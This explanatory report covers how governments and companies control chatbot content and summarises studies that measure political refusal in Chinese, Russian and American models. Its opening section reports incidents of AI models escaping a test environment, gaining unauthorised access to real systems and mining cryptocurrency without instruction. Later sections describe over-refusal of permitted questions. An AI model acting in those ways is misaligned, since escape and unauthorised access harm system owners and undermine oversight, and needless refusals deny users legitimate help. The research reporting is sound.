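The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and published its account a week later. In it, the institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened.

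OpenAI's disclosure earlier in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, the company came across a set it had missed and found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

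The fourth incident is good evidence that outside scrutiny can work even before the examiner has read anything. Anthropic also agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. METR can publicly contradict Anthropic's account, though it can't fine the company.

Little of this was compulsory. California's law on reporting critical safety incidents probably did not apply, because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but these models had acted against outsiders. Anthropic could have kept its own three incidents quiet, at least for a while. Its reasons to disclose them included its reputation for safety and the risk that the owners of the affected systems, an employee or a journalist would reveal them first,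 which is less likely in China.

Under rules in force since November 2025, network operators in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents to officials within hours, whereas California allows 15 days. A report that goes only to officials may help them respond, but other developers can't use it to check their own records for the same fault. California's reports are also confidential, but the state must publish anonymised summaries.

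Chinese developers sometimes disclose such behaviour voluntarily. In the December 2025 technical paper *Let It Flow*, a team linked to Alibaba reported that an agent it was training had begun using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Alibaba's own security systems had flagged the activity. The team described this in a short passage of a long paper about training methods, and many people learned of it only months later. No outside investigation is known to have followed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such incidents are rare at Chinese companies or mostly go undisclosed.

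## State-backed chatbots and how their content is controlled

Outsiders know little about how Chinese developers deal with dangerous behaviour in their models, but much more about how they handle political speech, because the Chinese state has published detailed rules for it. Content control is any measure that limits, for political reasons, what a model says or helps with. Governments do this in two ways. Some, such as North Korea's, build, own, finance or commission a chatbot themselves, which makes it a state-backed chatbot. Others, as China's mostly does, let private companies build chatbots and tell them what the chatbots may say. The United States has few political rules for private chatbots, but its government launched its own chatbot in September 2026.

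### Six places to apply control

A government can act at six points to keep a chatbot from discussing a subject, such as the Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

Developers can first control a chatbot's content through its training data. If they remove every page about the 1989 Tiananmen killings, the model learns nothing about them and, when asked, will say it has no information or make something up. Thorough removal is hard because references to the killings also appear in novels, court records and foreign news, and removing whole sources also removes useful knowledge. Some chatbots also search documents while answering, and their owners can control which documents are included.

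After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for responses that human or automated judges prefer. They use this method to make a model polite and have it refuse to help with bombs. The method can control political content equally well if the examples include refusals to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, or answers that give the official version of events. The model may still contain the facts but has learned not to give them.

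The third point of control is the system prompt, hidden instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Staff can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, which makes it useful when a new scandal breaks. However, models follow these instructions inconsistently, and users can sometimes get around them by rephrasing a question.

The fourth method of control is to filter questions and answers. Some filters look for forbidden words, while others are classifiers, small models that sort text into categories such as "political" and "harmless". In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's own service saw it write several sentences on a sensitive subject and then replace them with an apology, because the filter acted only after the answer had begun to appear.

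An operator can also limit the chatbot to certain subjects. This is simpler than listing everything forbidden, because the filter only has to recognise permitted questions. A chatbot restricted to chemistry would refuse questions about both 1989 and football.

Finally, the state can punish users for what they ask. To do this it must know who they are, and Chinese services generally require a phone number linked to the user's identity. Fear of punishment deters users before they type a question, so testing the model cannot detect this effect.

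Only the first two measures are part of an open-weight model, because training shapes the weights that the developer publishes. The operator's system prompt, filters, subject limits and user penalties are part of the service and do not come with the weights. A developer can publish a suggested system prompt or a licence with the model, but someone running it on their own computer can delete the prompt, and the developer would have to find and sue anyone who ignored the licence.

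Users can also change the restrictions that remain in a downloaded model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. This kind of retraining works best when the model already contains the relevant facts. If the developer removed them from the original training data, whoever retrains the model has to add them.

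### North Korea's Fountain of Wisdom

North Korea's chatbot has the most openly stated restrictions of any. 38 North, an American think tank that studies the country, described it in November 2026 after analysing state television footage. Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), a Reuters story on that analysis, gives its full name as "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom". Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built it with Phurunhanul Trading Co, a software company in Pyongyang, and they displayed it at a technology exhibition there from 19 to 30 October. The educational channel Ryongnamsan TV showed it on 17 November.

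North Korea's chatbot answers questions in Korean or English and can translate. A notice on its screen permits only questions about science and technology. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the next instruction in 38 North's translation: "Do not ask questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions." The notice then makes users solely responsible for the consequences of using the system "for malicious purposes".

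It is unclear whether that last sentence covers every forbidden question or only deliberate misuse, and a North Korean user would be unwise to assume the latter. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), "uncultured" is consistent with the language of the country's law against reactionary thought and culture. The law, passed in 2020, allows long terms of forced labour for people who watch South Korean films.

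Fountain of Wisdom therefore combines a subject limit with a threat to users. The footage also appears to show a classifier that screens questions before they reach the model.

The builders may have relied on these outer measures because they didn't control how the underlying model was trained. According to 38 North, it is more likely an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than one developed entirely in North Korea. A foreign model's training data would have included foreign press coverage of Kim Jong Un. Blocking every question outside science is much easier than training the model to forget or hide all of that coverage.

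Kim Min-jung of South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy told Radio Free Asia that a country under chip sanctions can adapt a published model because this takes only a few older chips, far fewer than training one from scratch. Export controls can stop chips at the border, but not a file containing a trained model's weights. Kim also pointed to a June 2026 paper in which North Korean researchers built a small model based on the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and used it to recognise handwriting. The paper shows that they can train a language model, but not that the chatbot uses foreign weights.

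Television pictures can't settle that question. They show an interface, a notice and something that looks like a filter, but not the hardware, what data the builders used, how often the answers are correct, what the filter blocks or whether it works. It is also unclear whether the demonstration was live, or whether anyone outside the exhibition can use the system. Harrison Dupré writes that North Korea "launched" the chatbot, but a display at a trade fair isn't enough to establish that.

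Kim thinks the government wants to satisfy people's curiosity through a channel it controls before they turn to foreign media. This is plausible, but a chatbot limited to science would satisfy only a small part of that curiosity. Impressing the audience of an educational channel may have been reason enough to build it.

In May 2024, the Financial Times reported that a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had built a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. It was for use inside the institute and could write reports, summarise documents and translate. The state shaped its content through the training data and didn't need to restrict public use, because the public had no access.

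### Chatbots that states own or finance

Gulf governments have funded models they want others to use, so the restrictions on these models are lighter and vaguer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models. It trained the early versions from scratch, mainly on filtered web pages, and published the weights. The policy for its largest early model, Falcon 180B, prohibits breaking any applicable law, harming children, spreading falsehoods to hurt others, and defaming people.

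Most American developers have similar rules. The phrase "any applicable law" makes the difference, because Emirati law punishes online speech that harms the state's reputation. A user in Dubai has to follow that law, but a user in Texas who downloads the same file can ignore it.

Humain, founded in May 2025, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is its chairman. Its chatbot, Humain Chat, runs on ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that the Saudi government's data and AI authority began developing. Some of the first ALLaM models started from Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and the authority trained another from scratch, according to a 2024 paper. Humain says the chatbot reflects Islamic and Middle Eastern values. That could mean good knowledge of Arabic poetry and religious practice, which foreign models often lack, or silence about the royal family.

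GigaChat, one of Russia's two main chatbots, belongs to Sber, the country's largest bank, in which the state holds just over half the shares. Sber says it trained its recent models from scratch, although the largest uses a design close to DeepSeek's. On certain subjects, GigaChat gives a stock reply that language models have no opinions of their own and that talk on sensitive topics may be limited.

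According to Sber's developer documentation, every answer from its GigaChat service includes a code for why it ended. The code "blacklist" means that the request fell under a restriction on subjects, which is applied by a filter outside the model. Sber published the weights of a very large GigaChat model in November 2025 without the blacklist, so anyone with enough computing power can compare the model with the service and see how many refusals come from training.

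Yandex, which makes YandexGPT and the voice assistant Alice, is a private company. In 2019, after pressure from the Kremlin, it created a foundation that can veto some of its decisions. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024. Yandex has said it started YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Emirati reasoning model K2 Think also started from Qwen2.5.

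One country's content controls could in principle reach another country's citizens this way, but probably little carried over in these two cases. Both developers used the base version of Qwen, which Alibaba releases before most of the later training on approved answers. They inherited Alibaba's choice of training data but did most of the training on behaviour themselves.

Russia has no equivalent of China's political test for chatbots. Instead, companies face pressure from politicians and from general laws, such as a March 2022 law that allows up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. In 2023, the party leader Sergey Mironov asked prosecutors to examine Kandinsky, Sber's image generator, after complaining that its pictures favoured Ukraine, even though Sber is mostly state-owned. A company that can't predict which answers will cause trouble with prosecutors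 has good reason to avoid a subject altogether. Tests of how often Russian models refuse to answer are a better guide to how much they avoid than the companies' own descriptions.

| Chatbot or model | Who owns or runs it | Underlying model | Known limits on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fountain of Wisdom, North Korea | State university and a Pyongyang company | Unknown, probably foreign and open-weight | Science and technology only |
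| Falcon, United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi government institute | Its own | Nothing unlawful, defamatory or harmful to children |
| Humain Chat, Saudi Arabia | Company owned by the sovereign wealth fund | ALLaM | "Islamic and Middle Eastern values" |
| GigaChat, Russia | Bank in which the state has a majority | Its own | Blacklist of sensitive topics |
| YandexGPT, Russia | Private company | Pro version 5 started from Alibaba's Qwen | Avoids some political topics |
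| America.gov, United States | Federal agency | Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok | Government services and official information |

State funding has so far produced useful national chatbots but not frontier models. China's system, in which private companies build the models, therefore matters more to the argument about authoritarian developers.

### China's rules for private companies

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Article 4 covers both political content and other harms, so a compliance department handles criticism of the Party and racist abuse as parts of one task. The article requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system,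 endangers national security, damages the country's image or encourages separatism. It also bans content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as violence, pornography and harmful falsehoods, and it requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and copyright.

Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. The reference to mobilisation fits King and colleagues' finding that social media censors cared most about posts that might help people act together. Since almost any popular chatbot can influence opinion, nearly every public one has to register.

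The Measures don't cover models that a company or university uses internally, or services that it doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The final text was also milder than the April 2023 draft, which would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. No company could have guaranteed that for text from the internet. The final version requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

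A company registers by applying through the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration. It submits its own safety assessment, its terms of service, its rules for data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials then test the model with their own questions. A company that only builds an app on another company's registered model goes through a lighter procedure. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, so the process has not stopped companies from launching many chatbots.

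The review can still be slow and opaque. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model failed at first for unclear reasons. The staff asked other companies what to change and made some guesses, and the model passed on the second attempt after several months.

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out the detailed requirements in a document in February 2024. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. Neither is formally compulsory, but a company that wants to register has to show that it meets them.

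TC260's requirements cover nearly every stage at which a chatbot's content can be controlled. Before using a source of training data, the company must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. People must then inspect at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The company must also have a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. If a user enters prohibited content three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company should suspend that user's service.

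The company must also write three banks of test questions and update them regularly. The minimum requirements in the 2024 document are:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn at random | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content, covering 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

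The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first contains eight kinds of political and social content that violate core socialist values, and the second contains nine kinds of discrimination. The bank of questions that a chatbot must refuse has to cover both groups. The other three groups are unfair business practices, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

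With the test in the last row of the table, TC260 prevents a cautious company from passing by having its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. The questions cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroes, as well as gender, age and health. A registered chatbot therefore has to talk about the political system, and do so acceptably. Tai found a similar approach in directives to Chinese newspapers, as the authorities moved from banning stories towards telling editors how to cover them.

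Companies still have reason to refuse more than the rules require. With 300 questions and a pass mark of 95%, a model may answer no more than 15 that it should refuse. If its true refusal rate on such questions is exactly 95%, it will fail by chance about four times in ten, depending on which questions are drawn. At 97%, it will fail only about one time in fifty. A developer that must avoid a delayed launch will therefore aim well above the threshold, and its model will refuse some permitted questions too.

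Even a model that exactly met both standards would refuse many permitted questions. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about Chinese politics and history, and the model is supposed to refuse 100 of them. It refuses 95 of those and 45 (5%) of the other 900, so about a third of its refusals are to questions the state wanted it to answer. The proportion of forbidden questions is invented, but the example shows why a refusal doesn't prove that an official banned the subject.

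The 2025 campaign shows how the Cyberspace Administration enforces these rules after launch. The regulator announced it in April, with two stages of three months each. The first stage dealt with the tools, including unregistered services, lessons in making fake videos of real people, poor control of training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Besides acting against 3,500 products, officials reported removing 960,000 pieces of content and penalising 3,700 accounts. The second stage targeted misuse of the tools, such as spreading rumours, impersonating others, running fake accounts and harming children.

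Much of this would be popular in any country, and several democracies have also passed laws against fake nude images. But the agency's totals don't separate political content from fraud and pornography, so they can't show how much of the campaign protected the public rather than the Party.

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, foreign users also get any changes the company made to its training to comply with these rules. The Measures don't apply to services abroad, so a developer could train a separate version for foreign users, but that costs money, and most companies publish the model they already have.

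### South Korea's plan for a free chatbot

Democracies finance chatbots too. In South Korea's 2025 presidential campaign, Lee Jae-myung promised everyone in the country free access to an advanced AI service. After he won, the science ministry chose five teams of Korean companies to develop a national model, gave them chips and data, and began eliminating teams in stages.

The strictest rule in that contest concerned where a model came from. In January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because the image-processing component of its entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry worried mainly about dependence, since a foreign supplier could change its terms or stop publishing its weights. South Korea therefore rejected even part of a foreign model, though it has no list of forbidden subjects comparable to North Korea's. North Korea probably accepted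 a foreign model and restricted its users.

A free national chatbot would still raise questions about content. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI but does not set political standards for its answers. However, the National Security Act has long made it a crime to praise North Korea, and the authorities block North Korean websites. A chatbot that explained the North's official ideology to a student would be useful, but its operator would have to consider that law. The government would also be paying for a service that answers questions about the government, and an independent body would be better placed than a ministry to decide how the chatbot should answer them.

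### America.gov and the president's claims

Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, runs it. Its chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and its answers draw on about 29,000 government websites. Choosing those sources is a form of control, because an agency can change the chatbot's answer by rewriting a page.

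On the first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump by repeating federal statistics and records. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) lists answers that the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale collected. The chatbot answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232, that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025, and that it found no support in official data for Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment.

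The Associated Press then saw the site begin to refuse "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. At about 9:15 the next morning, Avery Lotz of Axios asked who had won in 2020, and the chatbot replied that the service did not provide political commentary, "including election results". Lotz (2026) writes in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that a colleague in Arkansas asked the same question and was told that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again.

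Reports also differed on how far the change went. Dale found on 30 September that the chatbot no longer answered a question about inflation. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report from the same day carried by The Straits Times, found that it refused to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. The reporters may have asked at different times or in different words.

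### Who ordered the change

Nobody has established that anyone ordered a change to the chatbot. No memo or earlier version of its instructions has become public, and no official has been named. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated", which neither confirms nor denies a change. The General Services Administration had not answered questions about the chatbot's safeguards when Lotz published.

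The refusals may have innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy technology chief at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that a question about an election may fall near the model's limit for political topics, so whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours and gives them to later users, so many people could receive the same accidental refusal.

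Chance explains the mixed results of 30 September better than it explains the timing of the refusals. If each political question had carried a 30% risk of refusal from the start, ten in a row would have been answered only about 3% of the time, yet several news organisations collected such answers on the first day. Stored answers weaken that calculation, as does reporters' greater incentive to publish a contradiction of the president than a refusal. Even so, a sudden run of similarly worded refusals looks more like the result of a new instruction or filter than chance.

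If someone added an instruction, it might not have come from Trump. An engineer at the Design Studio could have tightened the settings after seeing the first headlines, or the agency could have wanted to keep a service for passports and benefits out of politics. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, told Axios that the safeguards could also serve the views of the president or the party. The public evidence is consistent with all of these explanations.

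One political instruction is known to come from Trump, who signed Executive Order 14434 on the day of the launch. The order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A week later, the art-news site Urgent Matter put about 40 questions to the chatbot. Schrader (2026) reports in *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words* that the chatbot used "Super Intelligence" when summarizing a federal arts agency's grant priorities, although the agency's page said "artificial intelligence". When asked for an exact quotation, the chatbot gave the agency's wording and cited the executive order as the reason it had used a different term.

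Other answers in the same test left things out. The chatbot described a July executive order on the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum group, mainly as a directive about signs on pavements, and omitted the order's finding that the museums' leaders could not be trusted to tell America's story honestly. When Schrader asked whether Trump had ever faced a lawsuit over art, it called the president "a private individual" and declined to answer. But it rejected three false premises Schrader had planted and reported the arts agency's budget history accurately. Omissions can be ordinary summarising errors, so they are weaker evidence of control than the refusals.

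Schrader also asked whether the chatbot had other directives about culture. It answered that it had no separate script for the subject and couldn't list its internal instructions. A model's description of its own instructions is poor evidence either way, because models can generate false descriptions or be set up to withhold the real instructions.

Unlike Chinese chatbots, private American ones don't have to pass a political test before launch, and anyone who disliked America.gov's refusals could use another service. Reporters published the change within a day, and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, publicised the original answer about 2020. A Chinese journalist who caught a government chatbot contradicting Xi Jinping would have nowhere to publish the story.

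In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order allowed suppliers to demonstrate this by disclosing their system prompts, among other documents. The government has not published the system prompt for America.gov. Dated copies of the prompt and any filter settings would show whether someone changed the instructions on 29 September.

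## What tests of political refusal have found

China's rules describe how officials want chatbots to behave. To find out how models actually behave, researchers send them political requests and count how often they refuse. The count alone doesn't show why a model refuses. If a model declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings, its developer may have trained it to refuse, it may lack information about the subject, or it may avoid anything controversial.

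Most of these researchers send their questions through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. This makes it practical to ask thousands of them, but the tests can miss controls that a company applies only in its own app.

### Questions about Chinese politics

Jennifer Pan, who worked with King on the 2013 study of deleted posts, later studied chatbots with Xu Xu. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), they asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. They drew the topics from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked.

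When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM (an early model from the company now called Z.ai) 10%. The five American models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused 0 to 2.8% of the time.

Missing training data could explain part of the difference between Chinese and American models. Censors have removed a great deal of political discussion from the Chinese web, so a model trained mainly on Chinese text might lack information about a banned protest. It should answer much more freely in English, where text about these events is plentiful. Pan and Xu therefore repeated the questions in English for every model except Ernie Bot. Models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

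The Chinese models refused much less often on the 30 of the 145 questions that were less sensitive, and the gap with the American models narrowed. The Chinese government allows public discussion of these subjects or publicises its own position on them, and Pan and Xu confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine had information on all 30 questions. If the refusals were due to the Chinese companies having less money, weaker technology or customers with different tastes, their models should have done badly on these questions too.

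This is good evidence that political sensitivity matters, but it doesn't fully rule out ignorance. Chinese training data probably also cover the subjects that a censored search engine covers.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) gave models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and asked them to repeat it, a task that requires no knowledge. In summer 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat about 31% of the pages on subjects sensitive in China, whether the text was in English or Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% of those pages and GPT-5 0.4%.

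Across all subjects, DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of the English pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1, whose stated reason was usually the length of the page. When DeepSeek refused a Chinese page, it returned an error code instead of a written answer, which suggests that a filter outside the model blocked the request.

Filters can also block requests that have nothing to do with politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. When they tested the Chinese services by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes told them to change the subject and then erased the conversation. Their main results don't include such measures, so the refusal rates may understate the censorship that users in China experience.

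The refusal rates are also old. Although the paper came out in February 2026, all nine models or versions that Pan and Xu tested, including DeepSeek's first widely known model, date from 2023 to early 2025. The rates describe the industry's early years and don't show how often a Chinese model refuses today.

### Changing only the place

Comparing Chinese models with American ones always leaves some doubt, because the models differ in many ways besides politics. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests about lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics, such as the minimum wage and pension reform, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. A request about Guangzhou and Wuhan became one about Lyon and Marseille, or about the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

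The table shows how often the models refused these requests in English.

| Models | China | Foreign country | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The tests with fictional towns show that the Chinese models were not reacting only to place names. Kimi K2.6 offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the same request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

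This is the strongest evidence that the Chinese models' refusals are politically targeted, since nothing else in the request changed. Two AI reviewers scored the answers, which could have introduced errors, but their scores closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480.

Russian models also seem to be most restrictive about their own country. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Both sometimes gave the same stock reply to many different questions. GigaChat's stock replies are consistent with the blacklist filter that Sber describes in its documentation.

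Other results fit this pattern less well. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, for no obvious Russian political motive. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but they refused most often in Arabic. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries, so a focus on domestic politics isn't unique to models from authoritarian states.

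Refusals made up only 3.3% of the roughly 156,000 answers. Some were probably justified, since a model should refuse to describe a minor diplomat it has no information about. Noels and colleagues tested models from about 2024, and both Russian companies have since released new ones.

### Requests to organise people

King and colleagues had found that Chinese censors cared most about posts that could lead people to act together. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models make the same distinction. Some of their requests had high collective-action potential, such as those for help organising a petition, boycott or strike. Others were for help with research or writing that a person could do alone. Half of the requests supported the government's position and half opposed it.

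The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the requests to organise people and 32.6% of the others. These averages cover all three kinds of place. The difference appeared whichever side the user took:

| Request to the Chinese models | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organise others | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15. A user who wanted to rally people behind the government was therefore more likely to be refused than one who wanted to criticise it on their own. Organising a non-political community activity raised the rate by only 8 points, so a general tendency to refuse requests about organising does not fully explain the result.

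The Chinese models restrict more than the censors King and colleagues studied. Those censors left most criticism online, while the models refused 42% of the requests to oppose a government without organising anyone. The models could usually distinguish these requests from requests to organise people. When Liu and colleagues asked them to label the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of those that involved no organising. ByteDance's Doubao refused even to label most of the requests about organising people in China.

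Liu and colleagues think companies' fear of penalties may explain the extra refusals. But ordinary safety training could also have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The refusals were also easy to get around.

### Telling censorship from caution

A model that refuses political requests may refuse many other requests too. Liu and colleagues therefore compared 58 requests for help with political abuses, such as manipulating elections or suppressing opponents, with 58 similarly serious requests for help with other harms, such as hacking. Relative to the other requests, the Chinese models refused the political ones more often than the American models did, by 18.4 percentage points.

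That result could easily be luck. Eight models can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and 17 of those splits produce a difference at least as large as the one between the Chinese and American models. The p-value is therefore 0.243, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference also disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The comparison by country of origin was therefore inconclusive, although the experiment with place names gave a clear result.

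*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026) offers a better way to separate censorship from caution. It tests whether models will write social media posts that spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state propaganda. A model can score well by recognising propaganda or by refusing to write about politics at all. To tell these apart, the benchmark also includes requests for posts on 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and on 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs.

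The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Claude Opus 5 was cautious about political posts in general, but not about criticism of China. DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 wrote almost any harmless post but refused most of those that criticized China. Kimi K3 spread only 25% of the propaganda claims, which made it look like one of the safer models, but part of that apparent safety may have been censorship.

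The harmless facts are a weak comparison, however, because a post about the Olympics is uncontroversial. Equally harsh and well-supported claims about other governments would have made a fairer test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also fell by 18 points on the claims about China, which suggests that some of the drop in every model comes from wariness about serious accusations. But wariness of that size can't explain drops of 55 to 78 points.

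Moonshot blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer. These blocks account for a little over a third of the cases in which Kimi K3 failed to write the post. The other failures were in the model's own answers, so many of them would probably remain in a downloaded copy.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is an exception. It wrote 92% of the posts critical of China that it was asked for. Quelle and colleagues tested only in English and reached every model through OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. A user in China might get very different answers from Z.ai's own chatbot.

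### Answers that hide something without refusing

A model can also withhold information while appearing to answer, which a count of open refusals would miss. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese on the four Chinese models, 23% of the political answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. In these answers, the model sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified advice that didn't help.

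Organising others had almost the same effect in both languages, at 29 points in Chinese and 27 in English. But the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese, and counting deflections as refusals removed only part of that difference. The reason is unclear, but the models may have been more willing to help with activity in China when the user wrote in Chinese, or less willing to help with activity abroad. Liu and colleagues treat the Chinese results as preliminary because disagreements between the two AI reviewers had not been resolved.

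False answers are harder to interpret. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as the arrest of the journalist Gao Yu. The rate ranged from about 8% to 22% among the Chinese models, with DeepSeek the highest, and from 6% to 10% among OpenAI's. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

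That answer hides the truth more effectively than a refusal would, because the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. But it looks more like an invention by a model that knew too little than a planned deception, since no propaganda official would have chosen that story. Censorship could still have caused this indirectly if it had removed Liu Xiaobo from the model's training data.

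Noels and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing models' answers. If at least 80% of the models gave answers accusing a politician of a crime, for example, the researchers counted leaving it out as "soft censorship". Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, the renamed Ernie Bot, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such information. So did Claude, an American model, though both tended to give shorter answers.

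This method works poorly for figures born in China, who matter most here, because the models' responses agreed on a crime or an achievement for only 9 of the 57. Most of the models are Western, so an omission may only mean that a model's response differs from a Western consensus.

### American models and restrictive governments

American models also treat some governments more gently than others. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested this by asking ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. It published the results in July as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have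 no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them.

The models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive governments and 14% of those about other governments. The researchers sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to them.

The averages combine two models from DeepSeek with eight from American companies. DeepSeek could account for the whole difference only if both its models had refused every request about the restrictive governments and none about the others. Individual answers show that American models also contributed to the difference. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story about the study, Claude would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand.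 Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it declined to write a flyer.

Such explanations aren't reliable, because a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its answer. Some models told the researchers that they never criticised named leaders, and then criticised Trump.

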